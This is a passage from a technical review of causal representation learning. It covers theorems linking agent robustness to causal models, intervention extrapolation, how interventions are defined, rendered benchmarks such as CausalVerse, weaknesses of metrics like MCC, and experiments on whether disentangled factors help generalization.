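The agent also knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a known treatment, and who must make good decisions without trial and error. They point out that unknown shifts are harder, so an agent needs at least the same knowledge to handle them. This is correct, but low regret may be impossible if the agent isn't told about the shift. The guesser sees nothing, so if it doesn't know whether someone has set Y to 0 or to 1, it will be wrong in one of those cases however much it knows about causes. An image classifier at least sees images, but it faces the same limit whenever the shift can't be inferred from them.

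The proofs cover only decisions that don't affect the utility by changing the environment. They apply to predicting Y, since a guess does not change Y, but not to most control tasks, such as a robot pushing a block. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such tasks, because this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

Finally, the observer has to know the utility and have a list of the environment's variables. Suppose that missing a 1 is three times as bad as a false alarm. The agent should then guess 1 whenever its probability exceeds 25%, and a flip at p = 0.625 would imply a probability of 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 instead of 0.8. The observer therefore cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its goals using behaviour alone, which matters if the agent may have learned the wrong goal. The theorems also have limited implications for CRL because they assume a list of variables, which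 CRL has to find.

### Information without a graph

An agent can meet the conditions of these theorems without containing a causal graph. A table that lists the right guess for every mixture has zero regret. An observer can calculate the 0.8 from it, but no entry in the table stands for X or for an arrow. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that any question about associations or interventions that can be answered from the model can also be answered from the policy. This equivalence leaves open whether the agent can use that information for anything else.

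Richens and Everitt present their theorems as a justification for CRL. The theorems most directly support the claim that, without further assumptions, no training method can guarantee low regret from samples of X and Y from one environment. The identifiability problems that CRL researchers study therefore affect anyone who wants such a guarantee. But the theorems do not show that CRL is necessary, because they apply to an agent regardless of how it was trained.

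A related result covers agents that do act on their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment with fixed rules. The agent sees the whole state, of which there are finitely many, and its goals consist of up to n steps, such as reaching several places in order. Its failure rate δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

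√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.10 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, and its action indicates which one is more likely to succeed. This method fails if the agent considers only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best policy for such an agent may contain no information about the probabilities.

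They also tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption.

These transition probabilities can contain less information than a causal graph. Suppose X and Y are parts of the same state, and X affects Y within a single time step. The probabilities give the joint distribution of the next X and Y, which is almost always compatible with X affecting Y or Y affecting X. An agent could pursue any goal in this environment without knowing which variable affects the other, but it would need to know this to adapt if someone intervened on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that generalizing to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalizing to new goals. Skill at a wide range of tasks is therefore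 weaker evidence of a causal model than skill under a wide range of shifts. They also caution that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Predicting the effect of a stronger action

The claim that a causal model is sufficient for robustness assumes that the model describes every mechanism in full. But a learner has to estimate the mechanisms from data, which may cover only part of a variable's range. This problem arises for variables such as dose or position, but not for on-or-off variables, which have only two values.

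Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study how to predict the effect of an action outside the range in the training data. Let A be the action, for example a dose, S the latent state that it changes, X the measurements and Y the outcome:

S := MA + V

X := G(S)

Y := ℓ(S) + W

M is an unknown matrix, ℓ may be nonlinear, and the noise terms V and W may depend on each other, for instance because an unrecorded patient trait affects both.

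Saengkyongam and colleagues first prove that the relation between A and Y alone is not enough to predict the average outcome at doses outside the data, because two models can agree at every dose in the data and disagree at others. Knowing S helps because the noise V gives S values beyond those that the doses alone would produce.

Suppose, as an invented example, that S := 2A + V, where V is a standard Gaussian, that the outcome is S² plus independent noise with mean zero, and that the data cover doses A from 0 to 1. The average outcome at dose a is 4a² + 1, but a curve fitted to these doses could take any shape above a dose of 1. Someone who can measure S will find some patients with an S of 3 or 4 and can learn from them that the outcome still follows S². They also know that each unit of dose adds 2 to S. At a dose of 2, S is 4 + V, so the average outcome should be 16 + 1 = 17.

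If V and W are related, a regression of Y on S alone gives the wrong curve. The remedy, from econometrics, is to calculate V as S − MA for each patient and include it as a second predictor, which separates V's contribution from that of S.

When S is hidden, an encoder has to recover it from X up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that requiring the encoder's average output to change linearly with A achieves this under their assumptions. Extrapolation therefore still works after the 45-degree rotation of the block and the lamp, which most CRL methods try to rule out. Transforming each variable separately, which the nonparametric theorems allow, is more of a problem. If a learner recovered S³ instead of S, the response to the dose would be curved, and the learner would have to straighten it before extrapolating. A disentangled representation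 is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of prediction.

Even perfect recovery of S may not help a nonlinear predictor outside the training range. If V always lay between −1 and 1, doses up to 1 would give values of S between −1 and 3, whereas a dose of 3 would give values between 5 and 7. The data would then contain no information about ℓ in that higher range. Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this by assuming that V can take any value, but the assumption helps less than it seems to when the sample is finite. With Gaussian noise and a dose of 1, S exceeds 4 in about 2.3% of patients and exceeds 6 in only about three in 100,000. A prediction for a dose of 3, where S averages 6, would depend on those few patients or on a guess about the shape of ℓ.

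The method also needs noise-free measurements and at least as many action variables as latent variables. In simulations, Saengkyongam and colleagues found that it can predict the effects of unseen interventions.

### Preparing for the worst without finding the latents

Another approach accepts that the latent variables may remain unknown. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, consider a hidden variable that affects both the input and the label. In their example, the input is a moral question, the label is someone's answer, and the hidden variable is that person's moral values. The prediction is then a sum over possible values:

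P(answer | question) = Σ P(values | question) × P(answer | question, values)

Abduction means inferring what kind of person probably answered, and deduction means predicting what such a person would say. A different group may hold different values, so abduction can change, but Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that deduction stays the same.

The training data determine only the overall rate across groups, which different rates within the groups can produce. Suppose 70% of answers approve of testing a risky drug on a volunteer, and 75% of the people answering are consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. These invented figures fit if 90% of consequentialists and 10% of the others approve, but also if 80% and 40% do. In a new population with 25% consequentialists, the first pair of rates predicts 30% approval and the second predicts 50%.

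Because the data don't determine which of these is correct, the method trains a predictor for the worst case. An adversary changes the abduction part of a network's features, keeping the deduction part fixed, to find a new distribution that is consistent with the training data but on which the predictor does badly. The predictor then adapts, and the two steps repeat. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the final predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error over all distributions the assumptions allow.

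The critical assumption is that every altered set of features corresponds to an input that could occur in the new environment, and that every such input corresponds to an altered set of features. Nobody can test this in advance, because the learner has no data from that environment. The method scored 76% on coloured digits whose colour cue reverses at test time, where the other methods scored about 10%, but its results on more realistic images were mixed. It scored 84.6% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. On OfficeHome, another set of images in several styles, it scored 69.3% compared with 66.5%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that on PACS the style of an image also changes how its shape relates to its label, so the label can't be deduced from shape in the same way across styles.

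This approach seeks robustness without recovering the hidden variable, but it still relies on a causal assumption, the stability of deduction.

### Which actions count as interventions

All of these results assume that a person can carry out an intervention and recognize it as one. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* argues that this is a serious problem if we recognize interventions by whether their results match the causal model, because then no experiment can prove the model wrong. In the paper's opening dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A also changes, to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When Omar finally gets the result she predicted, she takes it as proof that she was right.

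The paper then proves that four reasonable rules for matching actions to interventions lead to the same circularity:

- An action that produces the distribution the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
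- An action that creates dependencies the graph excludes does not count as an intervention.

Together, these rules imply that an action that changes the distribution counts as an intervention only if the model predicts its result correctly, so every model that fits the ordinary data passes every test. To avoid this, a researcher has to give up one of the rules, for example by requiring all actions to correspond to hard interventions. A model can then fail when an action has a result that no hard intervention would produce.

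Cholesterol is an example of what can go wrong. In a simplified model, each unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, the score rises by an average of 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol, so a model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease fits the observational data. But raising total cholesterol is not a definite intervention, because its effect depends on how it is done. Adding a unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and adding a unit of HDL lowers it by 1, while the model predicts a rise of 0.5 in both cases.

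Identifiability does not guarantee correct predictions about actions. A theorem may assume that each training environment changes one latent variable, but a later action may change several, and the recovered model can then be wrong about its effects. Ruling this out requires assumptions about every action anyone might take, as well as about the environments in the data. In most experimental science, protocols and background knowledge usually settle what counts as changing only one thing. The problem is more serious for CRL because there are no such conventions for a coordinate that a network has just learned.

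The paper proposes that researchers look for representations whose predictions hold under a stated matching of actions to interventions, instead of recovering the true latents. This standard is too weak by itself because, as the paper acknowledges, a representation that is always zero meets it. Saengkyongam and colleagues offer a partial solution. They regard direct interventions on latent variables as ill-defined and make predictions only about A, an action that someone can carry out and record. The robot commands in BISCUIT's data could play the same role. If A is a dose, for example, a researcher can test the prediction for a dose of 2 by giving that dose, without first deciding which latent variables it changes.

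## Recovery of known factors in rendered images

Checking whether a method has recovered the latent variables requires knowing their true values. These are known for rendered images, because a program sampled the variables from a known causal model before drawing the picture. Photographs have no such record, and a causal graph added afterwards may be wrong. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, examined the graphs that researchers attach to CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. In one graph, gender is a cause of whether the eyes are open. Another implies that age and gender are independent, although they were dependent in statistical tests on the photographs.

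### From a pendulum to city traffic

The standard image sets for testing disentanglement vary each factor independently, so they cannot test whether a method recovers causally linked variables. The simplest causal datasets, Pendulum and Flow, add a few physical relations. Pendulum has about 7,000 pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, in which the pendulum's angle and the light's position determine the shadow's length and position. Flow has about 8,000 pictures of water running out of a hole. Both have only four variables, and Sadeghi and Abd Almageed point out that Pendulum contains no causal chain and that Flow has no variable with two effects.

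von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, introduced Causal3DIdent, which has about 277,000 images of a three-dimensional object against a plain background. Its ten latent variables are the object's position and rotation (three numbers each), the position of a spotlight, and the colours of the object, the spotlight and the background. Unlike in the earlier 3DIdent, some of these variables depend on others.

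Lippe and colleagues made Temporal Causal3DIdent, a version of Causal3DIdent with successive frames, to test CITRIS. According to *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025), each variable depends only on variables in the previous frame, and an intervention replaces the variable's value with a random one. For example, an intervention on an angle can set it to any direction in the full circle. These rules match the assumptions of CITRIS, so the dataset tests whether training succeeds when the theorem applies.

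Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection, *CausalVerse*, with the software that animators and game studios use. It has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes, with 3 to 129 latent variables per scene.

| Domain | Scenes | Data | Latent variables and their relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in rooms | 4 | About 40,000 images | 19, such as clothing and body weight, with invented relations |
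| Physics, single images | 4 | About 160,000 images | 3 to 7, linked by physical laws |
| Physics, video | 6 | About 88,000 videos | Positions, rotations and velocities of falling, thrown or colliding objects |
| Robot manipulation | 5 | Videos from several cameras | Robot joints, objects and surroundings |
| Traffic | 5 | Videos of five simulated towns | Traffic lights, and the controls, direction and position of each vehicle |

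In the Cylinder Spring scene, for example, a cylinder presses down on a spring. The cylinder's height and radius determine its mass, and the mass and the spring's stiffness determine how far the spring compresses. Users can change the causal model and render new images, for instance with weaker gravity.

### How to score a representation

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). With true variables S_1, ..., S_D and learned coordinates Z_1, Z_2 and so on,

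MCC = (1/D) × Σ |corr(S_i, Z_π(i))|

where π is the one-to-one matching that makes the sum as large as possible. The matching matters because the order of the learned coordinates is arbitrary. When Sadeghi and Abd Almageed trained an ordinary disentanglement method on Flow and paired its four coordinates with the four factors in every possible order, another measure of dependence ranged from 13% to 67%.

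R-squared (R²) measures whether the learned coordinates contain the information at all. A researcher trains a regression f to predict a true variable, or a block of them, from the learned coordinates and computes

R² = 1 − Var(S − f(Z)) / Var(S).

The score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a regression that does no better than always guessing the average. Since f can use every coordinate, a rotated representation gets a perfect score.

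Some papers fit a separate regression for every pair of true and learned variables and arrange the results in a matrix. If the true variables are independent, a representation that separates them gives one entry near 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) averages the largest entry in each row and calls the result MCC. This differs from the MCC above because two true variables can be matched to the same learned coordinate.

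The structural Hamming distance (SHD) between the learned and true graphs counts missing, extra and reversed arrows. The learned variables must first be matched to the true ones, because a wrong matching can make a correct graph look wrong. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) uses the matching that maximizes the MCC.

### A high score without separation

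The MCC can mislead when factors are correlated. In the earlier model of a finger pushing a block, the positions F and B each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose a method returns the coordinates F + 0.5B and 0.5F + B. Its MCC is about 0.98, but moving the block alone changes both coordinates, so the method has not separated the two positions.

The covariance of F with the first coordinate is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and that coordinate's variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.8 = 2.05. Their correlation is 1.4/√2.05, or 0.98. By symmetry, B has the same correlation with the second coordinate, so the MCC is 0.98. The table compares this representation with three others. The regression used for R² can be nonlinear.

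| Learned coordinates | Separated? | MCC, correlation 0.8 | MCC, no correlation | R², correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and B | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F³ and B³ | Yes | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1 |
| F + 0.5B and 0.5F + B | No | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1 |
| F + B, twice | No, and information is lost | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The cubes recover the factors as well as the nonparametric theorems guarantee, yet they score lowest in the third column. Computing the MCC from ranks instead of raw values would correct this, because cubing a number doesn't change its rank, but it would not help with the mixtures. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) derive the general formula behind the third row and prove that the MCC of such a mixture approaches 1 as the correlation between the true factors approaches 1 or −1.

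### What the methods recovered in CausalVerse

Chen and colleagues tested four methods on three of the physics scenes with single images. Every method started from the same image network, which others had already trained on ordinary photographs. For comparison, they also trained that network with the true values as labels. These are the averages over the three scenes:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
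| Training with the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that the images contain the information about the factors and that the network can extract it. Three of the other methods also kept most of the information, but none came close to giving each factor its own coordinate. The best result in any one scene was an MCC of 0.68.

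These scores are not a fair test of the theorems, since the data did not meet their assumptions. Sufficient Change separates latents that differ between environments from those that do not, and its theorem requires 2n + 1 environments when n latents differ. The scenes had four camera views, enough for one such latent but not for two. Mechanism Sparsity is based on Lachapelle's theorem, which uses the effects of past variables or actions, and single images show neither. Chen and colleagues add that the graphs were not designed to be sparse. Multiview and Contrastive Learning are guaranteed only to recover blocks of variables, so a high R² with a low MCC is expected.

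Chen and colleagues cite Buchholz's paper for the method they call "Contrastive Learning", but the version they ran learns to match two altered copies of the same image. Buchholz's method learns to distinguish interventional data from ordinary data, and these scenes included no interventions. The low MCC for "Contrastive Learning" therefore does not count against Buchholz's theorem.

Recovery was harder in video, where five methods that use time or an auxiliary variable scored between 0.17 and 0.25 on the MCC in two scenes, one with a falling object and one with a robot in a study. Their R² ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Among them, iVAE had an MCC of 0.19 in both scenes, and the 2022 method of Yao, Chen and Zhang had 0.20 and 0.24. The two best methods used sparsity or a longer stretch of the past, but the differences between methods were small.

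Chen and colleagues suspect that the falling objects were too small in the picture. In *Causality meets reality* (2025), an article from his university, MBZUAI, Chen called the importance of object resolution the most surprising finding. The experiment cannot confirm or rule out that object size was the problem, because the methods used the output of an existing image encoder, which had shrunk each frame's height and width by a factor of eight. The videos have no supervised score to show how much information survived.

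Another test, on the pictures of people, removed the assumptions of Sufficient Change one at a time. With images from only one room, Sufficient Change had an MCC of 0.32, slightly below its score with all four rooms, while supervised training reached 0.86. When Chen and colleagues gave it wrong room labels, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than guessing the average. Wrong labels did more harm than using only one room. This matters for real data because someone has to decide which images belong to the same environment.

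The rest of the training objective also affects recovery. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Chen's, write the CRL objective as an ordinary task plus a causal constraint. The task might be to rebuild the image, fill in a hidden part of it, or match altered copies of it. On CausalVerse, how well a given constraint worked depended strongly on the task. A low score for one combination is therefore weak evidence against the constraint, and a difference in scores between two CRL methods may be partly due to their tasks.

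### An attempt to reproduce published scores

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed reran CausalVAE, a well-known method that uses labels to help learn a causal graph among the coordinates of a VAE. They used its public code and trained it ten times on each of two datasets. The scores, in per cent, are the maximal and total information coefficients (MIC and TIC), which measure dependence between learned and true factors. The figures after ± show the spread.

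| Dataset and score | Published | All ten runs | Best five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, MIC | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Pendulum, TIC | 81.6 ± 1.9 | 56.0 ± 19.5 | 66.9 ± 6.7 |
| Flow, MIC | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |
| Flow, TIC | 56.4 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 25.4 | 64.6 ± 1.2 |

On Pendulum, even the best five runs fell short of the published scores. On Flow, the best five matched or exceeded them, but the average of all ten runs did not. Scores varied widely between runs, much like those of the 12,000 models trained by Locatello and colleagues, which also depended heavily on the random seed. The public code did not include the experiments on faces, so nobody could use it to repeat them.

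The result shows that a published average with a small spread can hide many bad runs, but it covers only one method and does not give a failure rate for the field. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed describe missing or incomplete code as a common problem. They also found that four studies trained on different selections of the CelebA faces, ranging from 20,000 images to nearly all of them, which makes the studies' scores hard to compare.

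One proposed way to make comparisons easier is a single score, the area of a star-shaped chart with one axis for each metric, adjusted so that the order of the axes does not matter. On Pendulum, the score combined eight metrics, one for reconstruction, four for disentanglement and three for the quality of altered images. After scaling, β-VAE (a VAE with a stronger penalty) scored 0.590, a VAE that uses labels scored 0.586, and CausalVAE scored 0.534.

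The formula for the scaled area reduces to the average of the eight metrics, so the chart adds nothing to the comparison. The average also depends on how the metrics are scaled and which ones are included. The three image-quality metrics have no natural upper limit, so the best of the three models received a 1 and the worst a 0, and adding a fourth model could change all three models' scores. Without those three metrics, the average is 0.65 for CausalVAE, 0.55 for β-VAE and 0.54 for the VAE with labels, which moves CausalVAE from last place to first. None of the eight metrics measures whether a model found the right causal graph.

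### False positives and false negatives

Joshi and colleagues tested the metrics on representations computed directly from the true factors, without training an encoder, so they knew in advance what score a good metric should give. Besides the MCC and R², they studied the disentanglement part of a metric called DCI, which uses a regression trained to predict the factors to measure whether each coordinate is useful for only one of them.

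| Representation | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of strongly correlated factors | MCC up to 0.97 | False positive |
| Random numbers, with two samples per coordinate | MCC of 0.83 | False positive |
| One of ten independent factors, with the other nine missing | MCC and DCI of 1 | False positive |
| Mixtures spread over ten times as many coordinates as factors | DCI of about 0.80, up from 0.42 with 1.5 times as many | False positive |
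| Each factor split across several coordinates | MCC of 0.85, falling to 0.65 as the number of coordinates grows | False negative |
| All factors except one that two others determine | R² below 1, although no information is missing | False negative |

Random numbers get this result because, with many coordinates and few samples, some coordinate will correlate with each factor by chance, and the MCC's matching step selects it. Joshi and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per coordinate. This is a serious problem for large pretrained networks with thousands of coordinates, but much less so for a rendered dataset with a few latents and thousands of test images.

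Factors split across several latent dimensions matter more in rendered scenes. A network may represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle, but the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can use only one of them. Causal3DIdent has three rotation angles, so a method could recover them perfectly and still score below the maximum.

The Light Refraction scene in CausalVerse has a redundant factor. Its three latent variables are the angle at which light enters a liquid, the liquid's refractive index and the angle after refraction, and any two of them determine the third. A method that recovered the first two exactly and filled its last coordinate with noise would capture all the information in the three variables, but its MCC would be only about 0.67. Sufficient Change scored 0.68 in this scene. It probably did not recover the variables this way, because its R² was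 only 0.84, but part of the gap between an MCC score and 1 may come from the choice of variables rather than the method.

Correlation between factors is the most serious problem for CRL, because variables that cause one another are usually correlated. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when factors are correlated, but R² cannot show whether a method has separated them, which the MCC was supposed to test. In their survey of 62 papers on CRL and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025, 25 relied on the MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

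Their experiments used constructed representations rather than trained ones, so they do not show that any particular published success is false. They do give a reason to trust some successes more than others. Buchholz and colleagues reported a high MCC with few errors in the graph, and an ordinary VAE scored much lower on the same data. Varici and colleagues also reported a fairly high MCC with eight latents and several random targets, but their graphs contained many errors. Mixtures of correlated variables could produce that combination, although the errors might have other causes.

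With a simulator, researchers can partly remedy this by training on causally linked factors and then testing on rendered images in which the same factors vary independently. In the finger and block example, this would lower the first mixture's score from 0.98 to 0.89. Because 0.89 still looks good, they should also report the score of a deliberately mixed representation on the same images.

### From the simulator to real data

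Researchers can also change rendered data to find out why a method failed. Chen and colleagues rendered a new version of Cylinder Spring, with 40,040 images and as many views as the theorem for Sufficient Change requires. The MCC rose clearly, which suggests that the shortage of views had caused part of the earlier failure.

Nobody can run this check on photographs. The required number of views depends on how many latents differ between them, which a researcher who has not yet found the latents doesn't know. The researcher also can't calculate an MCC to see whether more views have helped. Success on rendered images is therefore good evidence that a method works when its assumptions hold, but it is no evidence that a particular set of photographs meets them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are handmade and that their images lack natural sensor noise.

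More realistic rendering would not remove every obstacle. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) found that CITRIS failed on both real camera images and synthetic images of the same system.

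## Tests of whether separated factors improve performance on shifted data

Recovering the factors behind an image helps with robustness only if a model built on those factors copes better when the data change. Researchers can test this without solving the recovery problem first, because a renderer can supply the true factors directly. The result depends on what has changed, and at least three kinds of shift are possible:

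| Shift | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar values | Squares on the left, other shapes everywhere | Squares on the right |
| Values outside the training range | All shapes, but only on the left | All shapes on the right |
| Changed correlations | Hearts mostly small, squares mostly large | Hearts and squares of every size |

Separated factors should help most with new combinations, since a model that represents "square" and "right" separately could combine them. Their benefit outside the training range is less clear, because giving position its own coordinate doesn't provide information about how images look at unseen positions. When correlations change, separation allows a predictor to ignore size, but training on small hearts doesn't particularly encourage this.

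### Drawing familiar shapes in unfamiliar places

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether VAEs with different degrees of disentanglement could redraw kinds of images missing from their training data. They used dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white images that vary in shape, size, angle and horizontal and vertical position. In the easiest test, they divided each factor into three ranges and left out one of the 243 combinations, small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. A harder test left out all squares in the right half of the image, and the hardest left out everything in the right half.

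Every model could redraw the ellipses left out of training, but none could redraw the squares left out on the right side of the image. The more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that they had seen there. Imperfect separation did not fully explain these failures, because when Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors, it failed on the same images. They found the same pattern with coloured three-dimensional shapes.

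Another task tests control of single factors by having a model change one property of an image to match a second image. The model's error is the negative log-likelihood of the correct image, so lower is better.

| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on the missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| All images with a certain pair of values | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
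| All values of a factor beyond a limit | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

Montero and colleagues conclude that the models relied on overall similarity to the training images. In the reconstruction tests, they ran only three random seeds per setting and reported the most disentangled runs, but reporting those runs should have favoured disentanglement.

### Encoder failure and predictor failure

Generating images is a demanding test, and many applications only need to extract information from them. Systems for these applications replace the decoder with a predictor that uses the encoder's output. If separating the factors barely improves performance on shifted data, the encoder may be producing wrong values for shifted images, or the predictor may be using correct values badly.

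In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. They rendered a million images of a robot finger and a cube, varying seven factors: the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. They trained 1,080 VAEs, some on pairs of images that differed in only one factor. The VAEs trained on pairs often separated the factors almost perfectly. They then froze each encoder and trained small predictors to predict the factors from its output.

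In the first set of tests, the encoder was trained on cubes of all eight colours, but the predictor was trained on only some of them, in one case only red. More disentangled representations gave lower errors on the other colours. In the second set, the colours were new to the encoder too, and the relationship was weaker. On photographs of the real robot, it was minor at best. Adding noise to the encoder's training images clearly helped in the second set but made no difference in the first, as one would expect if the encoder was the part that failed on new colours.

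The benefit in the first set also depended on the predictor, and was large for decision trees but mild for neural networks. The earlier example of a block and a lamp suggests why. Suppose a predictor learns to predict the block's position S_1 from the rotated coordinates (S_1 + S_2)/√2 and (S_2 − S_1)/√2, using only images in which the lamp's brightness S_2 is 0. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it may rely on the first alone. It then predicts S_1 + S_2, which is correct only while S_2 is 0. A regression that gives the two coordinates equal and opposite weights recovers S_1 at any brightness. Separating the coordinates would therefore prevent the tree's error but wouldn't improve this regression.

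*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) compared 17 methods on a wider range of shifts. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models to predict the factors in four image datasets, including one of photographs of real objects on a robot arm. The test images had new combinations of factor values, values in gaps between the training values, or values beyond the training range. Accuracy generally dropped, with the largest drop on the photographs.

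When a factor's value lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value closer to the training average. For example, if the average size in training is 2 and the test object has size 5, a model might predict 3. The models still predicted the other factors fairly accurately as long as only one factor was outside its range.

Across the disentanglement methods, the degree of separation correlated with accuracy (a correlation of 0.63), but these methods did worse overall than networks trained directly to predict the factors. When Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with the true factors, in arbitrary order and with arbitrary signs, the predictor reached an R² of at least 0.99 on the shifted data. This points to the encoder as the source of the errors, although the test was easy for the predictor, which only had to match each factor to the right output and correct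 its sign. Three of the methods had identifiability guarantees, but Schott and colleagues point out that these hold only for the training distribution.

In a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in the encoder. They trained encoders to output the true factors, which forces the representation to separate those factors on the training images. For a combination absent from training, such as a square on the right, the encoders output values shifted towards combinations in the training images.

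The exceptions were factors that affect different parts of the image, such as floor colour and wall colour. Models handled new combinations of these well because each factor has its own pixels. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so learning each one separately is not enough. This difference may explain why some earlier studies reported success. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) also describes the early positive results with disentangled VAEs as not robust. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still treats interacting factors as the hard case.

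A decoder can also fail on new combinations of factors, even when it receives those factors already separated. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot from its exact coordinates. The spots in the training images covered a square area except for a hole in the middle, so every horizontal and vertical position occurred in training, but not every combination. When given coordinates inside the hole, the networks drew several spots, roughly an overlay of training images that shared one coordinate with the target. Measurements inside the networks showed that later layers mixed the two coordinates.

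Liang and colleagues fixed this by making the network represent each coordinate in pixel space before combining them, for example as a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe that cross at the spot. The networks could then draw spots in the hole after training on little data. Correct factors were therefore enough for a predictor that only had to copy them, but not for a network that had to work out their joint effect on an image.

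### Robot control

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, studied acting on factors rather than predicting them. They trained 240 encoders on the same robot images, then used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to train 11,520 policies to reach or push the cube.

In the reaching task, disentanglement correlated weakly with success on colours that were new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, and did not correlate with success on colours new to both. The weak correlation disappeared after Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how accurately a small network could predict the factors from the representation. This adjustment could hide a real benefit if separation made the factors easier to predict, but any such benefit would probably be small because the correlation was weak before the adjustment.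 Penalizing the policies for using many inputs should have helped them exploit separated coordinates. The penalty improved generalization, but generalization still had no clear link with disentanglement.

Many of the policies were robust anyway. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, the average success score was 95%. Träuble and colleagues also ran 50 selected policies on the real robot with green and blue cubes, without further training, and about 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. The best predictor of success was how well a simple model could identify the factors in similarly shifted images. Training the encoder with noise also helped. Both findings suggest that the policies' success depended more on whether the encoder still worked on the new images than on whether it kept the factors in separate coordinates.

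### What an encoder has to do with new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a theorem about what generalization to new combinations of concepts requires. The theorem applies to a fixed encoder followed by a linear predictor for each concept. It assumes that the predictors classify every combination correctly after training on a few of them, and that every permitted training set leads to the same predictions. For three two-valued concepts, such as shape, colour and size, a permitted set can contain four of the eight combinations, such as a small red circle and three images that each change one of its properties.

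Under standard training, the encoder's output must then be a sum of one part per concept, and the directions for different concepts must be at right angles. With shape and colour, for example,

blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle,

where each term is the encoder's output for that image. If red circles lie at (0, 0), red squares at (1, 0) and blue circles at (0, 1), blue squares have to lie at (1, 1). An encoder that has never seen a blue square might put it at (0.2, 1) instead, and a predictor would then take it for a circle. This is the kind of mistake that the encoders in *Lost in Latent Space* made.

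The condition is weaker than disentanglement in that no coordinate has to correspond to shape or colour, so rotating all four points by 45 degrees preserves it. It is stronger in that it applies to combinations missing from the training data, on which an encoder can fail even if it separates the factors perfectly in training. Identical predictions are a strict requirement, which real models can be expected to meet only approximately.

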